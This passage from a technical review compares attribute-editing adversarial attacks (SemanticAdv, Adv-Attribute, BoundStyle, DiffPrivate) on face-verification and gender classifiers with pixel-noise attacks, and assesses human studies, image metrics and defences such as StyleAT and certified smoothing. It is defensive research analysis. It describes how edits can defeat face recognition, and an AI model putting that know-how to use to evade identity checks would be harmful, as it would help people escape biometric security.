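Qiu and colleagues collected 2,620 judgements from 77 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. In each trial, a worker saw an original photograph and its attacked version for two seconds, in random order, then had unlimited time to choose the one that looked more reasonable. Each worker could do at most 50 trials, and five workers judged each attacked image. If the two pictures were indistinguishable, workers would choose the attacked one 50% of the time.

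Participants chose SemanticAdv's images in 39.1% of trials and CW's in 30.3%. These images came from the strictest setting, which leaves the most visible changes. At a looser setting, with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, participants chose SemanticAdv's images in 45.4% of trials. Qiu and colleagues gave no CW figure for that setting.

We can use these percentages to estimate how often participants noticed the alteration, if we assume that they rejected the attacked image whenever they noticed it and guessed otherwise. If they noticed it in a share d of trials, they chose the attacked image with probability p = (1 − d)/2, so d = 1 − 2p. The estimated d is 22% for SemanticAdv and 39% for CW at the strictest setting, and 9% for SemanticAdv at the looser one.

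Qiu and colleagues reported the same margin of error, 1.96 percentage points, for all three results. This may be a mistake, because 1.96 is also the standard multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. If each attack received half of the 2,620 judgements, the margins would be about 2.6 points for SemanticAdv and 2.5 for CW. The nine-point gap between the two attacks would still be too large to attribute to chance.

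The result suggests that people prefer a visible edit to visible noise. It doesn't show that they prefer the edit to noise too faint to see, which CW is normally meant to produce.

Song and colleagues ran a similar test on handwritten digits. They raised PGD's perturbation budget until it fooled two hardened classifiers about as often as their generated images did. Annotators then saw an attacked digit next to a randomly chosen real one and had to pick out the attacked one. They spotted most of the generated digits, but fewer than they did of PGD's. For one classifier, they identified 76.8% of the generated digits and 92.9% of PGD's. For the other, the figures were 78.2% and 87.6%.

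### Checking the label with crowd workers

Song and colleagues had five workers label each generated image with a class, or with "N/A" if it looked illegitimate or fitted no class. In a trial run on real handwritten digits, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time. On CelebA gender classification, the attack succeeded 91.1% of the time when only faces with the intended label counted.

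Song and colleagues tried to generate images of the digit 1 that the two hardened classifiers would misclassify. Workers agreed that the images showed a 1 only 48.3% of the time for one classifier and 57.3% for the other. Without the workers' check, all of these images would have counted as successful attacks.

An attack searches for pictures that the classifier doesn't give the intended label, but this mismatch can result from a mistake by either the generator or the classifier. Suppose a generator edits 10,000 photographs of women and accidentally makes 1% of them look like men. A classifier that is right 99% of the time correctly labels 99 of those 100 faces "male". It also incorrectly labels 99 of the other 9,900 faces "male". Half of the 198 apparent successes are therefore the generator's mistakes.

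### Do people still recognise the face?

The recognition study by Shapira and colleagues used a convenience sample of 181 participants. Each participant judged 20 pairs of photographs of the same person and ten pairs of different people. In the same-person pairs, one photograph was unaltered, and the other was either unaltered or produced by BoundStyle or DiffPrivate.

The table compares their answers on same-person pairs with the average of the seven face models, weighted by the number of pairs in each dataset.

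| Attack and radius | Pairs that people recognised | Pairs that the models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | About 85% | 99% |
| BoundStyle, 1 | 65% | 88% |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57% | 80% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48% | 68% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33% | 42% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 55% | 56% |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 55% | 34% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47% | 27% |

A dodging attack is meant to make the model fail on a face that people still recognise. At its smallest radius, BoundStyle reduced recognition by about 20 percentage points for people and only 11 for the models. DiffPrivate came closer to this goal. At a radius of 5, people recognised over half of the pairs as the same person, while the models accepted about a third.

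The comparison is imperfect because Shapira and colleagues set the models' thresholds to accept 1% of different-person pairs, but could not set a threshold for participants. A participant who answers "different" whenever in doubt will reject many same-person pairs, including unaltered ones. Each group's drop from its own starting point is therefore more informative than the gap between the columns.

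Shapira and colleagues described the largest settings as stress tests, not realistic attacks. Their results support a much lower limit on the radius if the aim is to preserve identity. Even at a radius of 1, people recognised about a quarter fewer pairs than they did without an attack.

### What the automatic measures count

Human studies take time and money, so many papers rely on automatic measures of image quality. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixel values of two pictures. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

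$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

in decibels, and a higher value means more similar pictures. Noise that changes every pixel value by 8/255 gives about 30 decibels. A pair of glasses that changes 5% of the values by 0.5 gives about 19. PSNR therefore rates the glasses as far worse, however convincing they look.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two pictures, x and y:

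$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two patches. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The average over all patches is 1 for identical pictures. Making the skin evenly paler barely lowers this average because light and dark areas keep their pattern, while adding glasses lowers it more because the frames add new edges.

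Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a trained network and adds up weighted differences between the features the network computes for each. A lower score means the pictures are more similar. Its designers fitted the weights to human judgements of which pictures look alike. LPIPS follows human perception better than PSNR does, but it still counts an added pair of glasses as a difference because people can see them.

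PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all measure how close an edited image is to the original, so they test whether the edit is invisible. An attribute attack makes a visible change, such as adding glasses, so a more useful comparison would be with the same generator's ordinary edit, which adds the same glasses without the attack. Any difference between the two would come from the adversarial search.

For comparison, the typical change that the Latent Transfer Attack made to everyday photographs corresponds to a PSNR of about 22 decibels.

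Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of pictures. An image network called Inception converts each picture into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. The score can stay low despite visible edits if the results resemble the reference pictures overall, so it comes closer to measuring naturalness. But it doesn't compare each edited face with its original. If an attack turned each of 1,000 people into a different one of the same 1,000, with no repeats, the set of pictures would stay the same and FID would be zero, even though every identity was wrong.

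### The published scores

Jia and colleagues reported FID and MSE for their attack, Adv-Attribute, and for several others. These are the scores on the two face datasets:

| Attack | FID, FFHQ | FID, CelebA-HQ | MSE, FFHQ | MSE, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Attribute | 74.9 | 68.5 | 69.6 | 70.4 |
| PGD | 113.6 | 94.4 | 75.5 | 78.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 118.0 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| CW | 123.3 | 112.6 | 99.9 | 96.6 |
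| SemanticAdv | 138.2 | 127.3 | 96.0 | 97.1 |

Adv-Attribute has the best scores, but SemanticAdv has a worse FID than all three pixel-norm attacks, so editing attributes doesn't guarantee realistic images by this measure. The absolute FID values are less reliable than the ranking because each dataset's test used only 100 source faces, and FID needs many varied images to estimate a covariance matrix well.

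The MSE scores are hard to reconcile with the pixel budget. Jia and colleagues say they set ε to 0.3 after calculating the average pixel change in their own attack. An MSE of 69.6 is possible only if pixel values run from 0 to 255, and it implies an average change of at most 8.3 brightness steps, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a tenth of the stated budget. One of the two figures was probably calculated in an unusual way, so it is unclear how visible the noise was in the pixel-norm images.

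Song, Go and Jung (2026) used more measures on ImageNet photographs in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. Their attack, ASA, gives an image editor written instructions to change the background, the weather or an object's surface. They compared it with four attacks that mostly make small pixel changes. The similarity and FID scores below are for images made to attack one transformer model. Higher scores are better in the last five rows.

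| Measure | ASA | The four other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original (1 is identical) | 0.78 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| FID | 60.6 | 22.6 to 75.6 |
| NIMA-AVA | 5.30 | 4.43 to 4.96 |
| HyperIQA | 0.565 | 0.430 to 0.541 |
| MUSIQ-AVA | 4.08 | 3.66 to 3.76 |
| MUSIQ-KonIQ | 50.3 | 39.7 to 47.9 |
| TReS | 71.1 | 49.4 to 64.8 |

The last five measures score an image without comparing it to the original. ASA does better than all four other attacks on these measures, but worse than them on similarity to the original. A paper can therefore make either kind of attack look better by choosing which measures to report.

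A sharp photograph of the wrong object would also get good ratings, so ASA uses a multimodal language model to compare each successful edit with the original and check that the main object is still there. The same model proposes the edits. This check would be awkward to use on faces because the model would have to determine whether two photographs show the same person, which is the task under attack.

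### Visible faults

Some faults are obvious without any measure. Some of the faces that Joshi and colleagues edited are blurred or have severe artefacts, and Khedr and colleagues stopped at two attributes because the faces began to look unreal. One of the five attributes that Adv-Attribute can edit is "blurry", so the attack can make a photograph worse by design.

A fault in an edited face doesn't necessarily change the correct label, since a badly drawn woman can still be recognisable as a woman. But it makes a classifier's error harder to interpret, because the fault may have caused the error instead of the intended edit, such as adding glasses or changing the nose shape. Joshi and colleagues counted clean and badly distorted faces alike in their success rates, and didn't report how many of the faces that fooled their classifier looked like real photographs.

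### When the new answer is right

Suppose an attack adds a moustache to a photograph of a woman and the gender classifier switches to "male". The switch is an error if viewers still see a woman, but not if most of them now see a man, because the edit has then changed the correct answer.

An error of this kind may be statistically reasonable. In a made-up example with equal numbers of women and men, the rest of the face is 20 times as common among women, while moustaches are 200 times as common among men. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are 200 to 20, or 10 to 1, in favour of "male", so that is the best guess for an ordinary photograph. But if an attacker adds moustaches regardless of gender, the moustache is no longer evidence of gender, and the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of "female".

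This face is an adversarial example by Song and colleagues' definition, as long as viewers still see a woman. It isn't one by the definition of Stutz and colleagues, who required the original label to remain the most probable one under the data distribution. Human judgement is the better standard here, because the data distribution describes photographs that nobody has edited to fool the classifier.

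Joshi and colleagues included moustaches in both of their AttGAN attacks on the gender classifier, and eyebrows in one, but reported no human check of the results. In He and colleagues' examples, women with added moustaches still looked female, so many of the classifier's errors are probably real mistakes. But a moustache combined with heavier eyebrows could change the gender viewers see.

Borderline faces also need a stricter rule than a majority vote. If 60% of viewers would call a face female, it has about a 68% chance of passing with at least three of five workers' votes. Requiring all five to agree cuts that chance to about 8%, but also rejects nearly a quarter of the faces that 95% of viewers would call female. Reporting how the votes split would avoid having to choose a cutoff.

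Attacks on the age classifier are harder to judge because CelebA's "young" label describes how old a person looks, not their actual age. Any edit that makes a face look older can therefore change the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues edited gender, chubbiness and pale skin together, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 7%. All three can affect how old someone looks, so without asking viewers, we can't tell how many of the 93% of predictions scored as errors were actually wrong.

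In face verification, whether an edited face exposes an error depends on the attacker's goal. A dodging attack exposes one only if people still recognise the original person. An impersonation attack exposes one if people can see that the face isn't the target's, even if they no longer recognise the original person. SemanticAdv probably meets the condition for impersonation, because it mixes two versions of the same face and has little scope to produce someone else's. Adv-Attribute is less certain to meet it, because its noise depends on how the attacker's features differ from the target's and could make the edited face really resemble the target. Adv-Attribute relies on StyleGAN to preserve identity and reports no test with human viewers.

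## Do defences against pixel perturbations also stop attribute edits?

Defences against pixel perturbations mostly don't stop attribute edits. Filters that undo faint noise raised a face model's accuracy by at most six percentage points against BoundStyle, which searches StyleGAN3's latent code. Training on pixel noise gave mixed results. Training on edited faces works better, but even with the strongest defence of this kind, two models still rejected nearly half or more of the same-person pairs at BoundStyle's largest setting.

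### What a guarantee inside an ε-ball covers

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) defines the certificate as a radius r around a photograph x within which the model's answer never changes. If the method can't establish a radius, the model abstains.

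The usual way to get one is randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixels many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p_A$, the radius in $l_2$ distance is

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.99, r is about 1.16.

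Suppose an edit adds glasses to a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels and changes 5% of its 37,632 values by 0.5. The edited picture is a distance of about 21.7 from the original, almost 19 times the certified radius. The certificate is valid whether or not the model labels the edited picture correctly. Smoothing could also certify the model's label for the edited picture, but if the model has mistaken the woman in glasses for a man, the certified label would be wrong.

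Adversarial training has the same limit in its objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner search finds the worst picture inside the ball, and the outer search adjusts the weights θ to label that picture correctly. The objective does not include pictures outside the ball. The trained network may still do better on them, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

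### Networks trained on pixel noise

Qiu and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with SemanticAdv. They split photographs of ten people from CelebA into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from a face-recognition model to identify which of the ten people a photograph showed. For the hardened version, they trained on images attacked with seven steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The test used 20 steps of PGD with the same budget.

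| Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Under PGD | Under SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | – | 0% |
| Adversarial | 86.7% | 46.7% | 10% |

All of these percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test set probably had about 30 photographs. If so, the hardened network identified 14 of them under PGD and 3 under SemanticAdv. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

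PGD had to stay inside the ball that the network had trained on, while SemanticAdv had no pixel limit. With a larger budget, PGD would probably also have pushed accuracy well below 46.7%. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training stops protecting the network somewhere beyond the ball, but weaker evidence that adversarially trained networks are especially vulnerable to attribute edits.

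Jia and colleagues found a different ranking in 2022. They made impersonation images on two ordinary networks, MobileFace and FaceNet, and tried them on two hardened face models. One had gone through PGD training and the other through TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. These are attack success rates on FFHQ:

| Attack | PGD-trained model | TRADES model |
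|---|---|---|
| Adv-Attribute | 60.8% | 33.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 30.4% | 17.9% |
| CW | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| SemanticAdv | 12.3% | 4.0% |

Of the eleven attacks in this test, Adv-Attribute got past the hardened models most often and SemanticAdv least often. PGD's success rate was far below Adv-Attribute's and far above SemanticAdv's. The pixel attacks again had the large budget of 0.3, so most of their images were probably also outside the norm ball used in training.

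It is hard to tell how much the defences helped. The same PGD and Adv-Attribute images fooled IR152, an ordinary network, less often than they fooled the PGD-trained model. Jia and colleagues kept the PGD-trained model's original threshold without reporting its false positive rate (FPR), and a looser threshold could explain the difference. A fair test would compare each defended model with an undefended version of the same model at the same FPR.

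### Filters, purification and detection

An input filter changes every photograph before it reaches the model. Feature squeezing, for example, can cut the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file to 16, spaced 17 apart. If noise raises a pixel from 102 to 110, rounding to the nearest level returns it to 102. If an edit adds glasses and the frame darkens a pixel from 200 to 60, the filter outputs 204 for the original pixel and 68 for the edited one, so the glasses remain visible.

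Qiu and colleagues tested this filter along with JPEG compression and a slight blur. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, both SemanticAdv and CW still had high success rates. At one in ten thousand, SemanticAdv's success rate was slightly higher. The difference between the two attacks was therefore smaller than the example suggests, perhaps because CW's changes were too strong for the filters to remove.

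Shapira and colleagues found a much larger difference between BoundStyle and DiffPrivate. They tested six filters: blurring, JPEG compression, feature squeezing, spatial smoothing, random noise, and a denoiser that flattens small variations. With a ResNet verification model, the largest gain in robust accuracy was 6.0 percentage points against BoundStyle and 31.5 against DiffPrivate, which seems to rely partly on hidden pixel noise.

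Purification defences rebuild the photograph. DiffPure adds random noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the adversarial pattern. It raised robust accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6.0 points against BoundStyle. Shapira and colleagues suggest that DiffPure works when the attack's changes match the way a diffusion model works, as DiffPrivate's do. A simpler explanation may be that a BoundStyle face already looks much like an ordinary photograph, so the diffusion model has little to remove, and the rebuilding can blur or alter details that identify the person.

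In these tests of filters and DiffPure, the attacker had the undefended model but did not know about the defence. An attacker who knows about a filter can include it in the search, and Jalal and colleagues defeated Defense-GAN, an earlier purification method, in a similar way. The gains from filters and DiffPure are therefore probably close to the best case for the defender.

Another option is to detect attacked photographs and reject them. Qiu and colleagues tested a detector called AMI. It finds the neurons in a face-recognition network that respond to features such as the eyes and nose, and makes a second version of the network in which those neurons count for more. AMI flags a photograph if the two versions give different results for it.

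AMI caught 8% of SemanticAdv's images and 12% of CW's while wrongly flagging 10% of unaltered photographs. Flagging one image in ten at random would have done about as well. AMI failed against both attacks, so the result doesn't show that attribute edits are harder to detect than noise.

Even a perfect detector of edited photographs wouldn't identify the person in the picture. Shapira and colleagues point out that it would also reject legitimate users who had applied a beauty filter.

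### Training on what a generator can draw

If the trouble with adversarial training is the ball, the obvious remedy is to replace it. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, kept the two-part objective but let the inner search vary the input to a generator:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} J\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

Here δ might control the amount of snow or the brightness of a scene, and Δ is its permitted range. When no formula for such a change existed, they trained a generative network to produce it from unlabelled pictures. Their classifiers were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the baselines on parts of ImageNet-C, a collection of everyday photographs with added snow, fog and other disturbances. This tested robustness to bad conditions rather than to an attacker, because nobody had chosen the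 disturbances to fool the classifier.

Doing the same for faces requires a fast attack, because training has to produce new attacked images in every pass over the data. The StyleAT defence by Shapira and colleagues used 52,269 pairs of photographs and eight passes. At DiffPrivate's speed of about 79 seconds per image, attacking one photograph per pair in every pass would take about 380 days on a single graphics card. StyleAT uses only three steps of BoundStyle, at a radius of 3. On an ordinary ResNet, three steps reduced robust accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) to 51.2%, while the full 30 steps reduced it to 39.5%. Preparing StyleGAN3 for the training faces took roughly nine card-days, and training then took about four days on eight cards.

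StyleAT fine-tunes an existing face model with a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{cln}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cln}}+\lambda_{\text{sem}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}+\lambda_{\text{pix}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pix}}$$

Each is a triplet loss, which compares a photograph a with a photograph p of the same person and a photograph n of someone else:

$$\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(n,a)-\mathrm{sim}(p,a)+\mu\big)$$

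If a's similarity is 0.5 to p (the same person) and 0.4 to n (the stranger), and the margin μ is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. Training lowers the loss by raising a's similarity to p or lowering its similarity to n. In StyleAT, n is the stranger in the batch who most resembles a.

The three losses use different versions of $a$. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cln}}$ it is unaltered, which preserves accuracy on ordinary photographs. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}$, BoundStyle edits it. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pix}}$, two steps of PGD with a budget of 24/255 add noise to the BoundStyle edit, to prepare the model for attacks like DiffPrivate that seem to combine edits with noise. The weights were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2 for ResNet, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for RepVGG.

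The table shows robust accuracy against an attacker who has the defended model's weights. The numbers after the attack names are the limits on the latent change.

| Model and dataset | Defence | BoundStyle, 1 | BoundStyle, 2 | BoundStyle, 3 | DiffPrivate, 4 | DiffPrivate, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, LFW | None | 93.5% | 70.8% | 39.5% | 71.8% | 33.8% |
| | StyleAT | 97.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 86.6% | 47.2% |
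| RepVGG, LFW | None | 92.6% | 69.4% | 40.5% | 72.7% | 38.0% |
| | StyleAT | 97.2% | 84.7% | 54.3% | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| ResNet, VGG-Face | None | 84.0% | 59.6% | 34.6% | 30.3% | 17.4% |
| | StyleAT | 88.5% | 65.4% | 35.3% | 41.9% | 18.1% |
| RepVGG, VGG-Face | None | 80.8% | 60.3% | 32.0% | 32.3% | 17.4% |
| | StyleAT | 89.1% | 69.9% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 20.6% |

StyleAT helped in every column, including against DiffPrivate, which was not used in its training. Results on unaltered photographs fell by at most 0.6 points. At BoundStyle's largest radius, StyleAT added 11 to 14 points on LFW but only 0.7 for ResNet on VGG-Face, which is about one pair out of 156. The confidence intervals overlap at every setting on VGG-Face, but on LFW they are clearly separate at radii of 1.5 and above.

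The columns for smaller changes matter more in practice, because people usually failed to recognise the person at BoundStyle's largest radius. At a radius of 1, StyleAT gained 4 to 8 points. It could not gain much more on LFW, because the ordinary models already accepted over 92% of the pairs.

StyleAT looks much stronger against an attacker who doesn't know about it. With RepVGG on LFW and DiffPrivate at its largest setting, StyleAT's robust accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 69.9% for the best filter and 38.0% without a defence. That figure dropped from 88.9% to 50.0% when the attacker had StyleAT's weights.

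Shapira and colleagues also trained StyleAT without the pixel loss. Including that loss changed ResNet's robust accuracy against BoundStyle by about one point in either direction, but raised it by up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate. This comparison measures what pixel noise adds to a model that already trains on edited faces. The closest evidence on training without such edits comes from DOA, which trains on faces covered by adversarial patches. DOA raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate by 12.9 points at one setting, but lowered it against BoundStyle by up to 6 points.

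StyleAT's tests covered only dodging. Its training teaches a model to accept heavily edited photographs as the same person, which could conceivably make impersonation easier. The threshold keeps the false positive rate at 1% on unaltered photographs, but it doesn't limit how often the model would accept a face edited to match someone else's.

A comparison on a different task, distinguishing AI-made images from photographs, also favours training in latent space. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt and the Stable Diffusion model fixed and adjusted only the initial noise until a detector classified the generated image as real. They then added 6,000 of these images, correctly labelled as fake, to the detector's training data.

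Average accuracy on images from eight generators rose from 79.2% to 94.6% with this training. Adding images from pixel-norm attacks instead gave 81.8% to 83.5%. These figures measure a detector's accuracy on unfamiliar generators, not its resistance to attack. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the latent attack on 100 prompts, and its success rate fell from 75% to 25%.

The advantage depended on the detector. One based on ResNet-50 gained only 4 points on average, and its accuracy on images from the generator it had trained on fell from 99.3% to 84.1%. Part of the benefit may come from having 6,000 new images, since a pixel attack only adds noise to an existing picture. Training on the same number of new Stable Diffusion images without the attack would separate the effect of the attack from that of the extra images.

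### Certificates over a generator's latent space

StyleAT comes with no guarantee, and Shapira and colleagues suggest smoothing in the latent space as a way to get one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, used this method on generated pictures of birds and everyday objects. They added Gaussian noise to the latent code z, generated a picture from each noisy code, and took the most common label. If the top label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the answer stays the same for every change to z shorter than

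$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The guarantee applies to every picture that the generator G produces from a code within R of the original code, even if thousands of the picture's pixels differ from the original.

The guarantee covers only faces that the generator produces from codes within the radius. A real photograph of the same woman in glasses may have no code within that radius, or no code at all, and a different generator would cover a different set of faces. The guarantee also starts from G(z), which is only an approximate copy of a real photograph. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by testing only generated pictures.

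Robey (2024) faced the same dependence in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* with another method, which uses a solver to check a set of latent codes instead of sampling from it. The proof applies to real changes only if the images generated from those codes include those changes.

A latent certificate for face verification would also need a lot of noise. To cover BoundStyle's smallest radius, 1, with $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, σ must be about 0.43. If the latent code has 512 numbers, the length of a typical noise vector is then 0.43 × √512, or about 9.7, which is more than three times BoundStyle's largest radius. Random directions usually change a face less than an adversarial direction does, but the model would still have to recognise the person in 99% of the pictures generated from the noisy codes.

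Zhang and colleagues also certified changes to named attributes. They switched each attribute on or off at random with a small probability, and derived how many switches can be made without changing the most common answer. When the number of changes is small, a defender can check every case instead. The 17 attributes in SemanticAdv, for example, give only 154 combinations with at most two changes. Neither approach would protect against SemanticAdv itself, because it mixes two versions of a face, and the mixtures lie between the settings that the certificate covers.

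Certificates for simpler changes don't need an image generator. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) derives them for blur, shifts and brightness correction, which have known formulas. For changes that are harder to analyse, such as zoom blur, *GSmooth* (2022) trains a second network to imitate the change and proves a bound for the imitation. As with a latent certificate, the bound's relevance depends on how accurate the network is.

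Niazi and colleagues published the newest certificate in November 2026. It uses real photographs instead of a generator. For each picture x, they find the 500 most similar training pictures and calculate the main directions in which these vary. They then add noise only along these directions, with more noise where the variation is greater. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends $r\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ along direction j, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction.

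With noise restricted to certain directions, a smile classifier gave correct and certified answers for 92% of 100 CelebA photographs at σ = 0.5. This share, called certified accuracy, was 45% with ordinary smoothing, but only because the noise was so strong that the classifier always answered "no smile". The two methods add different amounts of noise at the same σ. If neighbouring photographs typically differ by 0.2 at a pixel, the restricted method adds noise of about 0.1 there at σ = 0.5, while ordinary smoothing adds 0.5. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and their tests with equal amounts of noise suggest that restricting the directions still helps.

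The 92% also doesn't measure the size of the certified regions, since any radius above zero counts. With 100 noisy samples per picture, r can't exceed about 0.75 at σ = 0.5, so the region extends at most three-quarters of a standard deviation in each direction. The region has at most 500 dimensions and doesn't cover a picture with any change outside them. A pair of glasses drawn by AttGAN would almost certainly include such a change.

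A classifier can give the same answer throughout the certified region and still be wrong. Niazi and colleagues list altered smiles and opened or closed mouths among the variations their noise produces. If a smile disappears somewhere in the region, a smile classifier with a valid certificate must misclassify some of the images in it, because the certificate guarantees that its answer stays the same.

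## What does each kind of attack reveal about a face model?

A successful pixel-norm attack shows that a face model responds to patterns people can't see. With an attribute attack, researchers can also identify a visible property, such as eyeglasses, that seems to have changed the model's output. This explanation can be misleading, because the attack may succeed because of details that have little to do with glasses, and a generator that adds glasses may also alter the rest of the face.

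### Why faint noise works

The main explanations for why models are vulnerable to pixel-norm attacks come from work on toy networks and everyday photographs rather than faces, but they don't depend on the kind of image.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the problem to the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

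$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose a smile classifier uses the curve of the mouth, with a usefulness of 0.8, and a faint skin texture, with a usefulness of 0.5. If noise within the budget can lower the usefulness of the mouth curve by 0.1 and that of the texture by 1.2, their usefulness under attack is 0.7 and −0.7. Ordinary training still rewards the classifier for using both, because the texture helps on ordinary photographs even though it misleads on attacked ones.

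To show that such fragile features exist, Ilyas and colleagues added faint noise to each CIFAR10 training picture until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the picture with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". The visible content of these pictures was almost useless for predicting their labels, yet a new network trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures. The noise must have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly robust network, while the same training on pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network's features produced one with almost no robustness.

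Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples don't work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, since a network should be able to learn good representations from truly useful features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. On a face, the equivalent might be a fine edge at the corner of the mouth.

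*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) examines the network's internal representations instead. A layer can represent more features than it has units if each feature is a direction and the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose one feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and activations below 0.3 have no effect. An ordinary photograph that fully activates two of the others causes a false activation of 0.2, which is below the threshold. An attack that activates all 50 by only 0.1 causes a false activation of 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is above it.

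Gorton and Lewis found that in toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. A PGD attack raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from about 126 to 351, as expected if superposition contributes to vulnerability. They concluded that superposition is at least one cause, but couldn't say how much of the vulnerability it accounts for.

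A third explanation concerns the size of the set of images that a network assigns to a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was over 90% confident in, say, "cat". They repeated this many times and calculated the variances $\lambda_j$ of the resulting images along their main directions. The effective number of dimensions is then

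$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The dimension measure d is 4 for four equal variances and about 1.06 for variances of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. CIFAR10 pictures have 3,072 pixel values. By this measure, natural pictures of one class had about 10 dimensions, while the set that a standard network assigned to the class had about 3,060. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture, so a small change is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have lower-dimensional sets, but the most robust still had about 250 dimensions.

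The method probably exaggerates how well the high dimension of these image sets explains vulnerability. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, so if a tiny change turns noise into a confident "cat", the altered images still vary in nearly all of them. Measuring a high dimension is then partly the same as measuring a short distance. Even so, for CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, the set of images matching a string of random letters was just as large as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

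These explanations can all be true at once. Gorton and Lewis suggest, for example, that training on the mislabelled CIFAR10 pictures worked because the noise activated combinations of useful features. But an engineer couldn't use any of these explanations to find out whether a gender classifier depends on hair length or make-up.

### What SemanticAdv's ranking measures

SemanticAdv's edits to the mouth and eyebrows succeeded less often than its edits to colour or the whole face. Either the verification networks are more robust to changes in local shape, as Qiu and colleagues concluded, or larger edits let the search adjust more features.

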